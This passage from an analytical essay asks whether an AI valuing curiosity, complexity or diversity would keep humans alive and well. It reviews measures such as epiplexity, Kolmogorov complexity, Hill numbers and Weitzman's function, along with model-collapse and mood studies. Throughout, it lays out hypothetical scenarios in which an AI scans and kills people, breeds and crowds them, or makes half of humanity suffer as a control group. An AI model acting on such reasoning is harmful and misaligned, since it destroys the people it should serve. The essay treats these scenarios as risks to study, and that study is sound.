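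It could also get more structure out of the same data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which a reader can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the players had reached it. The second format had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead. Rearranging the records of old games produced the extra structure without any new players.

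For data that people keep producing, the outlook is somewhat better. Many kinds of data follow a scaling law, a formula for how a network's error falls as it trains on more of them. From such a law, Finzi and colleagues derived the epiplexity of D tokens (words or pieces of words) when computing power is plentiful:

S = β ÷ (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

Here D₀ and β are constants that depend on the kind of data. S never stops growing, but the structure gained from each additional token shrinks in proportion to D^(−β). A 2022 study of language models put β at 0.28 for text. With that value, an observer that has read a thousand times as much learns about 14% as much from each new token.

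If the law continues to hold, an AI that reads people's writing will never find them completely uninteresting. But each page will teach it less than the one before, and if it reads faster than people write, it will have to wait for new pages. An unfamiliar source would, at first, teach it more per page.

This formula measures structure without subtracting what the observer already knows, so a library keeps its score after the AI has read it. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which takes the observer's current model as given and counts only what the data would add. Under this version, a library that the AI has thoroughly learned scores close to zero, as does any person whose behaviour the AI can already predict as well as its computing power allows.

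### Novelty that the observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a property of a system that keeps producing things. These could be papers from a research lab or aircraft from a design office. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after it has studied the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

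- Novelty: for every t and every later item T, there is a still later item T′ with a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: studying more items always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television that shows plain static fails the first condition. The observer learns that every dot is random, and from then on no frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that switches at intervals to an unrelated random channel fails the second condition, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones. The encryption box also fails the second condition, because old keys don't help with new ones.

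Whether something counts as interesting depends on the observer. In an example from the paper, a system designs one aircraft after another. A mouse can't learn the design principles, an engineering student finds the designs new and instructive, and a superintelligent alien may understand them all without finding anything new. Similarly, someone who already knew the perfect strategy for the board game Go would learn nothing from AlphaZero. If a superintelligence can already anticipate anything humans will come up with, human civilisation fails the novelty condition for that observer, even though people still surprise one another.

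Hughes and colleagues add that a system can be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion variants, kept developing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to limits on the size of the agent's network and the variety of its tasks. Human culture is far richer than AdA's world, but how long it stays novel depends on how fast the observer learns as well as on the culture.

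Even when people meet both conditions, a machine can meet them too. Suppose a machine stores an endless supply of coin tosses and each day reprints its list with the next toss added. On day 4, an observer who has read the latest list knows the first 4 entries of day 10's list and must guess the other 6. By day 7, it has to guess only 3, so studying more lists helps. From day 4, the list for day 100 has 96 unknown entries, so later lists are always harder to predict. The machine satisfies the definition for ever, and for an observer of any intelligence, by printing noise that the observer can memorise.

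The definition allows for this kind of result because the observer chooses what counts as an error. An observer that didn't care about coin tosses would not count them as errors. Hughes and colleagues say that interest enters their definition through this choice, so the definition can't also be used to predict what an AI will be interested in. They give priority to human observers for safety, because people can't oversee a system whose products they no longer understand. This reason for keeping AIs comprehensible to people does not make people interesting to AIs.

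An AI may not need an outside source of novelty. The paper notes that a system can be its own observer, as AlphaGo was when it learned from games against itself.

### Interest as a forecast

An observer knows how much compression progress an object allows only after studying it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, argue that a curious system needs to judge in advance which objects are worth studying. They therefore define interestingness as a rule of thumb for predicting future compression progress, and ask when past progress reliably predicts it.

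In their model, the observer looks for shorter descriptions of an object by trying programs that run for longer and longer. Occasionally it finds a new regularity, and the description suddenly shrinks. Let m be the complexity of the model, in bits, at the last such discovery, and let t be the complexity the search has reached since. The difference g = t − m then measures how long the search has gone without a discovery. Whether the observer should expect another one depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives to different objects before studying them, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compared three priors.

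The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. The expected increase in m from future discoveries is then about

g × 2^(−(g−1))

or 0.3 bits when g is 5, 0.02 when g is 10 and 0.00004 when g is 20. The algorithmic prior favours strings with short programs. It gives more hope when much of the object remains unexplained, but the hope fades almost as quickly. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run, and under it the observer expects no further discoveries at all.

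An AI that followed these forecasts would keep studying people while it kept making discoveries, and would give up soon after the discoveries stopped. A faster learner would reach that point earlier. The AI might also give up too soon, since the model allows for objects that yield a great discovery after a long gap, though they are rare under all three priors. The formulas can't predict how long any of this would take in practice, because the model measures running time on a scale that grows faster than any computer could follow.

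Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that these priors describe the real world, where a long series of discoveries seldom ends abruptly. They suggest that some objects contain regularities at every scale, so that each discovery opens up new puzzles. Their examples are living things, the weather, the climate, the Mandelbrot set (a fractal that a few lines of code can draw) and Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that follows a handful of rules). An AI with a prior that favoured such objects might study life for a very long time, but it could also explore the Mandelbrot set or the Game of Life without keeping anyone alive. Nobody has yet defined a prior that picks out such objects, so it isn't possible to say which would keep yielding discoveries longest.

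They also consider using language models to judge what people would find interesting, but object that an AI may learn nothing from something that teaches a human. They acknowledge that all general intelligences might eventually share one idea of what is interesting, which would help people if that idea included people.

The encryption box remains appealing even with forecasting. Once the AI has the key, it can learn nothing more from that box, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that artificial data may often stop yielding anything new in this way. But an AI that had opened a thousand boxes and saved 10⁹ bits each time would have excellent reason to expect the same from the next one.

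## Living people against records and simulations

An AI that wanted to keep learning from people might not need them alive, because it could scan them and then study the scans or run them as programs. Any measure that scores only a description of people will rate a good scan as highly as the people themselves, so a preference for living people has to come from something else.

### Why a record scores the same as its original

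Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication and logical depth are all computed from a string x that describes an object. If x describes a city, a perfect scan of the city in the same code is also x, so each measure gives the city and the scan the same score. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write that Kolmogorov's approach considers only the object, "irrespective of the manner in which the object arose".

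The AI might store the scan in another format. If a program f converts x into the stored file, a theorem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* limits the file's complexity:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The same theorem applies to the program g that converts the file back, so K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + K(g) + c. The two scores therefore differ by at most about the length of a conversion program, which is the same for a village as for a planet. Scoring the physical hard drive instead of the file doesn't favour living people either, because a short program can read x off a description of the drive, so the drive is at least about as complex as x.

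Changing the format of data preserves its logical depth if the conversion is fast in both directions. Full compression is an exception, because the shortest program that outputs the data looks random and is therefore shallow. An AI that valued depth would have to leave its scans uncompressed.

An exact copy barely raises the score, so losing either the scan or the people would lower it equally little, but people need food and land. At 10¹⁵ bits per person, a record of the synapses of eight billion people would fill 10²⁴ bytes. Hard drives that each hold 30 terabytes and weigh 0.7 kg could store this in about 23 million tonnes, whereas the people weigh some 400 million tonnes. If it kept only the scan, the AI could use the remaining matter for something else.

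Running the scan as a program adds little complexity. If a simulator starts from a scan y and runs for t steps, the complexity of the result is at most about K(y) plus the length of the simulator plus log₂ t. For a thousand years simulated in nanosecond steps, the number of steps adds only about 65 bits. A simulator that uses coin tosses can add a bit with each toss, but those bits are noise.

### The case for leaving people undisturbed

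The best argument for keeping the originals appears in a LessWrong essay, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, whose author calls it speculative and asks for criticism. The argument doesn't require an AI that values complexity for its own sake. It holds that almost any superintelligence would preserve complexity as a means to its other goals:

1. Intelligence is compression. A learner that captures the world's patterns in a better compressed form has more accurate beliefs, which help it pursue any goal.
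2. Simulation is "sterile", because an AI that runs one only unpacks patterns it already has.
3. Complexity that nobody has simulated is scarce. Most of the universe is empty, and stars and gas planets contain few patterns.
4. Humanity is the richest known deposit of it.
5. Interference would spoil the data, so a superintelligence with nothing to fear from people would leave them alone and watch.

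The essay's example is an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It might one day meet a rival that wants to make screwdrivers instead. Some pattern in human civilisation might help the paperclip AI win, so destroying humanity would destroy training data.

The essay cites the environmental movement, the protection of Nicobar islanders from contact, and the sterilising of Mars probes as evidence that power brings respect for complexity. Sterilising the probes fits the claim about spoiled data well, since a microbe from Earth could ruin a search for Martian life. But the essay lists only cases in which humans held back, and they have also driven many species extinct as their power grew.

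The first step is broadly right, because a better predictor is also a better compressor. However, an AI with a goal needs only the patterns that would change what it does. An AI preparing for a rival superintelligence would probably learn more from other AIs, which it could build and test, than from another century of human history. Information about people would be worth keeping only while it was more valuable than the best other use of the Earth.

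A commenter disputed the claim of scarcity, asking how likely it is that a flourishing society left in peace is the best of all the arrangements of molecules that could teach an AI something new. The commenter's alternatives were people toiling in "the creativity salt mines", a more compliant engineered species, or "some carefully designed chaotic mechanism". The mechanism is the weakest, because chaos produces a lot of noise and may contain few patterns. The engineered species is a better suggestion because it would be physical and unsimulated, and so a new deposit by the essay's own standard.

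### What a simulation can teach

A theorem supports the second step. The information that x contains about y is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

For any program f,

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c

where c depends on f but not on x or y. Let x be a scan and y the people as they really are. Processing the scan can't reveal anything about the people that was not already in it, apart from the small amount that the program itself contains. If the scan has missed a 20-bit password, a simulation can only guess it, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a proof that adding randomness to the processing increases the information only with negligible probability.

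The theorem counts everything that a learner with unlimited computing time could extract. Such a learner would know the best move in any chess position from the rules alone, but AlphaZero, with limited computing time, had to play against itself at length to become superhuman. Finzi and colleagues compare this to mathematicians deriving new knowledge from axioms without outside information. Self-play in chess, which the essay uses as its example of sterile simulation, is one of the clearest examples of a simulation that gives new knowledge to a learner with limited computing time.

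One could defend the essay by answering that AlphaZero learned about chess, not about the world. It had the exact rules of chess, whereas an AI's model of people may be wrong, and the AI will learn wrong lessons from a wrong model. This reply is fair, but it makes the value of the living depend on the quality of the scan. If physical laws are short, the theorem applies to living people too. Given a complete scan and those laws, the only new information in the next year of human life would come from chance events and outside influences. People can teach an AI more than their simulations can because the scan left something out, the simulation is too crude, or chance intervened.

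### Facts collected once and facts still to come

The essay calls humanity "the Potosí mine of pure complexity", after a mountain in Bolivia that supplied much of the Spanish Empire's silver. The comparison is unfortunate because the Spanish used forced labour in the mine. It also treats humanity as a deposit that someone can collect once and take away.

Much of what an AI could learn from people already exists in their anatomy, genomes, languages, libraries and memories, and a sufficiently good scan would capture all of it. No scan can contain what people will do next, because it hasn't happened yet. The AI might be able to compute part of it, but would need living people for the rest.

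A brain already stores far more information than a person can add in new information over a lifetime. A scan of one brain's synapses would collect about 10¹⁵ bits. A fast typist, producing 10 bits of new information a second, would have to type nonstop for three million years to match that. Many of the synaptic bits are probably noise or repetition, but even if only one in a thousand mattered, the typist would need three thousand years. An AI that wanted as much human data as possible would therefore have good reason to scan people soon, but only a modest reason to keep them afterwards.

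### What model collapse shows about fresh data

In response to criticism, the essay's author compared interference with people to training a language model on text generated by earlier models. Such training can damage the model, an effect researchers call model collapse. Their experiments come closest to testing how much a learner needs data from outside itself.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. The model generated a continuation of each passage, which gave a new data set of the same size. They trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church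 towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

Rare cases disappear first. If a fact turns up once in every M passages on average, a sample of M passages will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample can't pass the fact on, so later generations of models can't recover it.

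Shumailov and colleagues concluded that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable. They said developers needed to preserve the original data and keep obtaining new data that no model had written. An archive can preserve the original data, so only the need for new data gives an AI a reason to keep people alive.

Later work suggests that archived human data provides most of the protection against model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers. They pointed out that the alarming early results assumed that developers delete all their data after training each model, which nobody does. They still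 expected models to lose some rare cases, but noted that the leading AI companies had already stored plenty of human text.

Synthetic data can even help. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. Web pages rewritten by a model were no better for training than the originals. But models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster when data was plentiful. Textbooks written from scratch by a model were worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show what happens over many rounds.

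Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. The smallest figure comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which studies simple statistical models that repeatedly learn from their own output. In one example, each data point is a row of switches that are either up or down, and the model learns how often they are up. Chance shifts this estimate slightly in each round and nothing corrects it, so the model eventually produces only rows that are all up or all down. Adding one outside data point in each round prevents this, however many points the model generates itself. In some cases, a prior (a built-in assumption about which values are plausible) prevents it without any outside data. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that the team has found similar behaviour in another class of models and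 hopes to test larger neural networks.

Other results suggest that a small amount of real data may not be enough for an AI. *Strong Model Collapse* reports that, in a regression problem, as little as one synthetic item per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the kind of model behind many image generators on an artificial data set. Errors built up when 10% of the data in each round was fresh, but the model stayed stable at 90%. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and recovery as nearly impossible. However, a developer who still had the real data could train a new model from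 scratch.

These studies support the essay's view that a learner needs data other than its own output. They give much less support to keeping people alive, because "fresh" data in the diffusion experiment means new samples from a source that never changes. Samples stored long ago would do just as well if there were enough of them. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula also allows any outside source, including an archive. A learner needs data that people have produced recently only if it is meant to keep up with people as they change.

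### Scan, discard and simulate

In his reply to Musk on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then vaporise the originals as "unnecessary and inconvenient". It would run many crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and perhaps a few detailed ones. He compared the crude ones to the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are just bundles of preferences about traffic. The superintelligence would then simulate a trillion other lifelike beings, lose interest in the subject and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

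The essay's warning about spoiled data doesn't rule this out. Killing people after a scan can't contaminate the data already recorded. It ends the supply of new data, which matters only if the AI still wants that data. Leaving people alone also limits what an observer can learn, because watching a society shows what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. With a simulation, the AI could change one event, run the same century again and compare the results.

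Alexander's AI takes a risk, though, because crude simulations leave things out and it would have no living people to check its conclusions against. Suppose the scans have missed something worth V to the AI with probability p, and keeping people alive uses resources worth C to it. The AI should keep them alive for now if pV is greater than C. This is the strongest form of the essay's argument, since C could be small for an AI that can use the rest of the solar system, and killing everyone is hard to undo.

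But p falls each time the AI checks a simulation against real people and finds no difference. A scan detailed enough to rebuild people would also make their deaths less final from the AI's point of view. And checking doesn't require eight billion people. A random sample of 10,000 can estimate most percentages to within about one point, though it would miss whatever happens only in large societies.

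### Properties that would break the tie

Some physical measures, including Φ and energy rate density, rank a living person above a stored scan. Φ also ranks a brain above a simulation of it on an ordinary computer, but energy rate density would favour the simulation. Engineered artifacts can outscore people on both measures.

A measure that required more detail would also favour living people over records and simulations. No hard drive could hold a description of an adult down to the motion of each molecule. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics also rules out an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so no scan could perfectly replace a person if the measure counted detail at that level. But nearly all of the extra detail is thermal noise, and an AI that valued it would get more by heating the person's body until it boiled than by keeping the person alive.

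Another option is to reward only new information. Let sₜ be everything the AI has stored by time t, and let the score for the next year be K(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ), where xₜ₊₁ is the state of the world a year later. An unchanging record that the AI has already stored scores almost nothing, and so does a simulation without coin tosses if the AI has stored its program and starting state. Living people score well, but a machine that tosses coins can score better.

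A term for causal history would raise an object's score because of how it came about, much as collectors pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. Two objects with identical descriptions could then have different scores, so the AI would need reliable evidence of where each one came from. Someone would also have to decide which histories count, since a preserved brain has the same past as a living one until the moment of preservation. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an AI that cared about its history might keep human brains "in amber" or store their atomic arrangement in a file. In the most plausible survival story its authors know of, distant aliens buy the record of Earth and run digital copies of the people in it.

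Even the file has a causal history that leads back through the scanner to a living person. A rule that required the same matter to persist would exclude the file, but it would also exclude most adults, whose bodies have replaced many of their atoms since childhood. Nor would it connect children to their parents, from whom they inherit copied DNA and very little matter. To protect future generations, the rule would have to count birth as a continuation of human history and scanning as a break in it. It would also have to require that the result be alive, which no measure of complexity does on its own.

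## Flourishing people against altered or suffering ones

A rule that protected living people would still leave an AI free to decide how they lived. Humans keep more than 20 billion chickens alive, but few people would say these chickens live well. Whether people would live well under such a rule depends on the flourishing premise, that the measure scores them highest when they flourish.

### Breeding people for a score

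Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry as a test case in If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, because the word is less seductive than "truth" or "beauty". Human bodies are symmetrical and people make car wheels, so one could argue that an AI that valued symmetry would keep people. Their first reply is that the same atoms could form something more symmetrical. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the AI has an unusual idea of symmetry that ranks humans very highly. It would still have reason to do three things:

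1. Clone the highest-scoring person alive, or engineer people who score even higher.
2. House these people as cheaply as possible, which leaves resources for more of them.
3. Replace them once it can make something that scores higher for the same cost.

Farmers have done much the same to animals. They bred hens to lay faster, and factory farms keep the hens in miserable conditions because that makes eggs cheapest to produce. Some meat chickens now grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals mate, and several companies are trying to make beef without cows, which would leave farmers little reason to keep cattle. Farms that treat chickens better do so because some people care about the chickens as well as the eggs.

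The first two steps follow from arithmetic. If an AI has resources R, and keeping each person uses c of them and adds m to its score, its total score is mR ÷ c. Breeding raises m and crowding lowers c. The world uses about 2,400 watts per person, roughly a third of it to produce food. An AI that supplied only food could therefore keep about three times as many people on the same power.

This arithmetic assumes that scores add up. If a measure adds little for near-copies, a large group scores barely more than a small one, so the AI has less reason to crowd people together. But it would also need fewer people, and it could still save resources by giving them minimal housing.

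The comparison with farming works best for products that animals still yield in confinement. Caged hens lay well, but cheetahs are hard to breed in captivity, so a farmer who wanted cheetah cubs would have to treat the adults with more care. The second step would fail if people were interesting only when free and well.

### Half of humanity as a control group

Curiosity could give an AI a reason to make people suffer even if it didn't care about saving money. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that an AI interested in both flourishing and suffering might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happened.

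Half is the best proportion for a simple experiment. Suppose the AI wants to know how a condition affects some trait, and the trait has a standard deviation of σ among people. If n of N people live under the condition and the rest don't, the standard error of the estimated effect is

σ √(1/n + 1/(N − n))

which is smallest when n is N/2. With only 1% of people in one group, the error is about five times as large.

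An AI would rarely need eight billion people for one comparison, since two groups of 10,000 would estimate the difference between their averages with a standard error of only 0.014σ. But it might study conditions in combination, which would take many more people. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which would take about 10 million people at 10,000 per combination. Twenty conditions have about a million combinations, which would take about 10 billion people, more than are alive.

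Alexander gives a precedent from animal research. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats, but after learning what happened they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He also points out that an AI may be curious about the wrong part of a person. If fingerprints turned out to be the least predictable thing about people, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. An AI curious only about existing people might ban them from having children, because children would complicate matters.

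### Why the definitions ignore welfare

Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth, the assembly index, energy rate density, Φ and compression progress have no term for how well anyone is doing. If someone keeps a diary that rates every day from 1 to 10, mostly with 8s and 9s, replacing each rating r with 11 − r turns most of them into 3s and 2s. The entropy of the ratings stays exactly the same, and their Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth hardly change, because subtracting from 11 is a short, fast step.

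Energy rate density can even rise with illness. Each degree of fever increases a person's resting energy use by about 10%, so someone lying in bed at 40 °C scores about 1.6 W/kg, compared with 1.2 when healthy.

Real unhappy people differ from happy people in how they behave as well as in how they rate their lives. If unhappy people do fewer things, or more predictable ones, a measure that rewards variety will tend to favour happy people. If variety makes people happy, an AI that increased variety would make them happier. If the causation runs the other way, the AI could make people happier in order to make their behaviour more varied.

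### Mood and variety in ordinary lives

In 2020, Heller, Shi and colleagues, in *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*, used one of the formal measures to study this link. They tracked the phones of 132 young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months and asked about their moods every other day. For the 122 who answered often enough, they calculated each day's roaming entropy:

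RE = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ ÷ log n

Here pⱼ is the share of the day spent in place j, and n is the number of places in the area. The formula is Shannon's entropy, scaled so that equal time in every place gives 1.

People reported more positive moods on days with higher roaming entropy (p = 0.014), but their negative moods were no weaker. The number of new places they visited predicted positive moods better than roaming entropy did. Both relationships were weak, as the test statistics imply correlations of roughly 0.04 for roaming entropy and 0.08 for new places, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Visiting more new places predicted a better mood the next day, and the reverse was also true, so each may affect the other. Heller and colleagues said that only an experiment could settle this. Experiments on rodents do suggest that variety can improve well-being, since animals raised in varied enclosures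 play more and cope better with stress than those in standard cages.

Catherine Hartley, who co-led the study, has since found more evidence for the link. *Members in the Media*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a second study by her group that also combined location data with happiness ratings. *Exploration and Risk-Taking*, the association's interview about the group's work on adolescents, calls exploration and good mood in the first study "highly correlated", which is far too strong for a correlation of 0.04. A replication by an unconnected group would be more persuasive.

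Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory concerns the other causal direction, and holds that positive emotions widen the range of things people notice and think of doing. She and Christine Branigan showed people film clips that made them feel amused, content, angry, anxious or neutral, then asked them to list up to twenty things they would like to do. People listed more things after the happy clips than after the neutral one, and fewer after the unpleasant clips.

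Jäger and Rüsseler (2016), in *Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire*, repeated these experiments with 85 people in each. Good moods did broaden attention. People in good moods did not list more actions than the others, though they did list more social ones. The attention result may not hold for all positive emotions, since other researchers have found that pictures of delicious desserts narrow attention. Roth, Bencker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the validity of the broaden-and build theory of positive emotions*, note that few studies have tested every part of the theory and that it is ambiguous in places.

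The evidence from depression is stronger, though the studies are small. In 2015, Sohrab Saeb and colleagues tracked the phones of 28 adults for two weeks. People who divided their time less evenly between places tended to have more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of −0.58 between evenness and symptoms. The team found a similar pattern among 48 students, mainly at weekends. Anxiety may also reduce variety. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025) reports that it disrupts the partly random choices that help people explore a changing environment.

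However, whether variety goes with higher or lower well-being depends on what varies. A 2015 meta-analysis of more than 11,000 people by Marlies Houben and colleagues found that the emotions of people with lower well-being varied more. An AI that rewarded varied movement might make people slightly happier, but one that rewarded varied feelings might make them less happy.

Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate propose that variety is part of a good life in its own right. They define a psychologically rich life as one full of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective, and distinguish it from a happy life and a meaningful one. When Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose among the three, only about 7% to 17% in each country chose the rich life. Most of this research relies on self-reports. Their view also gives an AI some reason to cause people hardship,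 because Oishi and Westgate think that unpleasant experiences, such as living through a disaster, can make a life richer.

### What the correlation leaves open

These correlations describe lives that people already lead. Even if an AI could only choose among ordinary days, a correlation of 0.04 would not help people much. The most varied day in a thousand is about 3 standard deviations above average in variety, so its expected mood is only about 0.12 standard deviations above average.

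An AI could also raise roaming entropy in ways that the studies didn't test. Someone who spends 16 hours a day at home and 8 at work has a roaming entropy of 0.92 bits, before division by log n, which is the same for everyone in the area. A prisoner whom guards move to a different cell every hour, through 24 cells a day, scores log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits. The phone study included no such prisoner, so its results don't show how this would affect someone's mood. Heller and colleagues ask whether the link depends on people choosing their own movements.

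The correlation between visiting varied places and being in a good mood may hold because people are free to choose where they go. They go to new places when they expect to enjoy them, and stay at home when they are ill or sad. If an AI chose the places for them, this reason for the correlation would disappear.

### Hill numbers and similarity

Measures of diversity seem to offer people better protection, since they apply to a whole population and a varied humanity should score well. Ecologists most often use the Hill numbers. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of a community, its diversity of order q is

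D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q determines how much rare species count. At q = 0, D is the number of species, however rare. As q approaches 1, D approaches the exponential of Shannon's entropy (with natural logarithms). At q = 2, D is 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ², and at very large q it depends only on the most common species. A community of 50 equally common species has a D of 50 at every order.

Hill numbers treat any two species as equally different, so six species of barnacle are as diverse as six species with little in common. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, corrected this by giving each pair of species a similarity Zᵢⱼ, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average similarity between species i and a randomly chosen member of the community is then

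(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

They call this the species' ordinariness, and use it to define

D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At q = 2, D is 1 divided by the average similarity of two members chosen at random. If each of N people counts as a separate species and every pair is 0.99 similar, the average similarity is 0.99 + 0.01/N, because two random choices pick the same person with probability 1/N. For eight billion people, D is about 1 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01. If an AI made 100 minds with nothing in common, two random choices would pick the same mind one time in a hundred, so the average similarity would be 0.01 and D would be 100.

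Changing q doesn't help people in this example. Everyone is equally ordinary, and D is then the same at every order. It does matter how similar people are to one another:

| Similarity of each pair | D for eight billion people |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.001 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 8 billion |

Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective because someone must decide which characteristics matter. Two strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across their whole genomes, but may look very different in the genes that the immune system responds to. An advocate for humanity could likewise ignore everything that people share and compare only their memories and personalities. But this would make many other things look dissimilar too. If every pair has a similarity of 0, D is a count, and the AI would make as many different objects as it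 could, whatever they were.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents related measures for machine learning that apply the Hill formula to the eigenvalues of the similarity table. These eigenvalues indicate in how many independent ways the population varies. At order 1, the eight billion people score about 1.3, still far below 100. At order 0, they score eight billion because the slightest difference counts in full, but eight billion of anything else would score the same if no member were an exact mixture of the others.

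### How many people the optimum contains

An AI could keep both the minds and humanity. If people have nothing in common with the 100 minds, D is 101 for the minds and one person in equal shares, and 101.01 for the minds and all eight billion people in the best possible shares. The highest-scoring mix therefore includes people, which is not true under most measures. But the first person adds 1 to the score and everyone else together adds only 0.01, so the AI could gain more by replacing the rest of humanity with one more unfamiliar mind.

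Population size doesn't count either. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, note that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same, because only the species' shares matter. They also show that the most diverse community may exclude some of the available species. In a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common, adding an eleventh pine species would make the forest more like a pure pine forest and could lower its diversity, in which case removing that species would raise it again. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) had already noted that maximizing diversity can mean "completely eradicating certain species".

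This could happen to people. Suppose that an AI makes one kind of mind that reasons as people do and another that shares their emotions. Each has a similarity of 0.6 to people and 0 to the other. If people and the two kinds of mind each make up a third of the population, the average similarity is 0.6 and D is 1.67 at order 2. Without people, the average similarity is 0.5 and D is 2. No share of people would raise D above 2.

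People would be safer if the similarity between two species were based on a family tree, for example as the share of evolutionary time before they separated. Leinster and Meckes proved that the most diverse mix then includes every species on the list. But a few caged people would be enough to represent humans, so individual people would not be protected.

### Weitzman's diversity function

The economist Martin Weitzman's measure gives people a much higher score. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, defined the diversity V of a set S by

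V(S) = max over i of { V(S without i) + d(i, S without i) }

where the last term is the distance from i to its closest relative among the others. When all distances are equal, each new member adds that distance to the total. If two people who are 0.99 similar are 0.01 apart, each additional person adds 0.01, and eight billion people score about 80 million. The 100 minds, each at a distance of 1 from the others, score about 100. Under this measure, humanity overtakes them at about 10,000 people.

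If there were as many minds as people, the minds would again outscore the people by about 100 to 1. An AI with limited resources would therefore choose people only if each mind needed more than 100 times the resources of a person. It would choose a person who lives on 130 watts of food over a mind that needed a 120-kilowatt rack of chips. But the rival could also be a warehouse of objects with nothing in common, which would score as well and use hardly any power.

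Under Weitzman's function, the AI would again have reasons to breed and crowd people. Each extra person adds the same amount to the score, so housing people more cheaply would let the AI raise the score by adding more of them. It could also double humanity's score without adding anyone, by altering people until every pair was 0.02 apart.

Any one person would matter little, because everyone has close relatives. Weitzman found something similar when he applied the function to the world's 15 species of crane. He estimated that the whooping crane, with about 150 birds left in its one wild flock, had a 35% risk of extinction in the wild within 50 years, compared with 1% for the sandhill crane. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chances was worth more than twice as much as the same improvement for the whooping crane, which has several close relatives.

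Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* criticises the general version of Weitzman's function because it lets an object add more to a large set than to a small one. In their own model, the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Each attribute counts once, and no weight can be negative. If suffering is an attribute with positive weight, adding one suffering person to a happy population raises its score, and curing that person lowers it. Hill numbers lead even more directly to Alexander's control group. If "flourishing" and "suffering" are the only two species and have nothing in common, D is 1 when everyone flourishes and reaches its maximum of 2 when half suffer.

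Weitzman kept diversity separate from the other reasons for saving a species. He wrote that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful or inspiring. He allowed conservationists to add such benefits to the diversity score. Someone could add human welfare in the same way, but it would have to count for more than whatever variety the AI could gain by making people miserable.

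## Measures that name humanity in their definition

An AI that values structure, depth or variety in general can get these from things other than people. One fix is to write humanity into the formula, as Sebastian Benthall tried to do in 2014 by adding a description of humanity to logical depth. Machine-learning researchers have since tried using a model of human taste instead to determine what counts as interesting.

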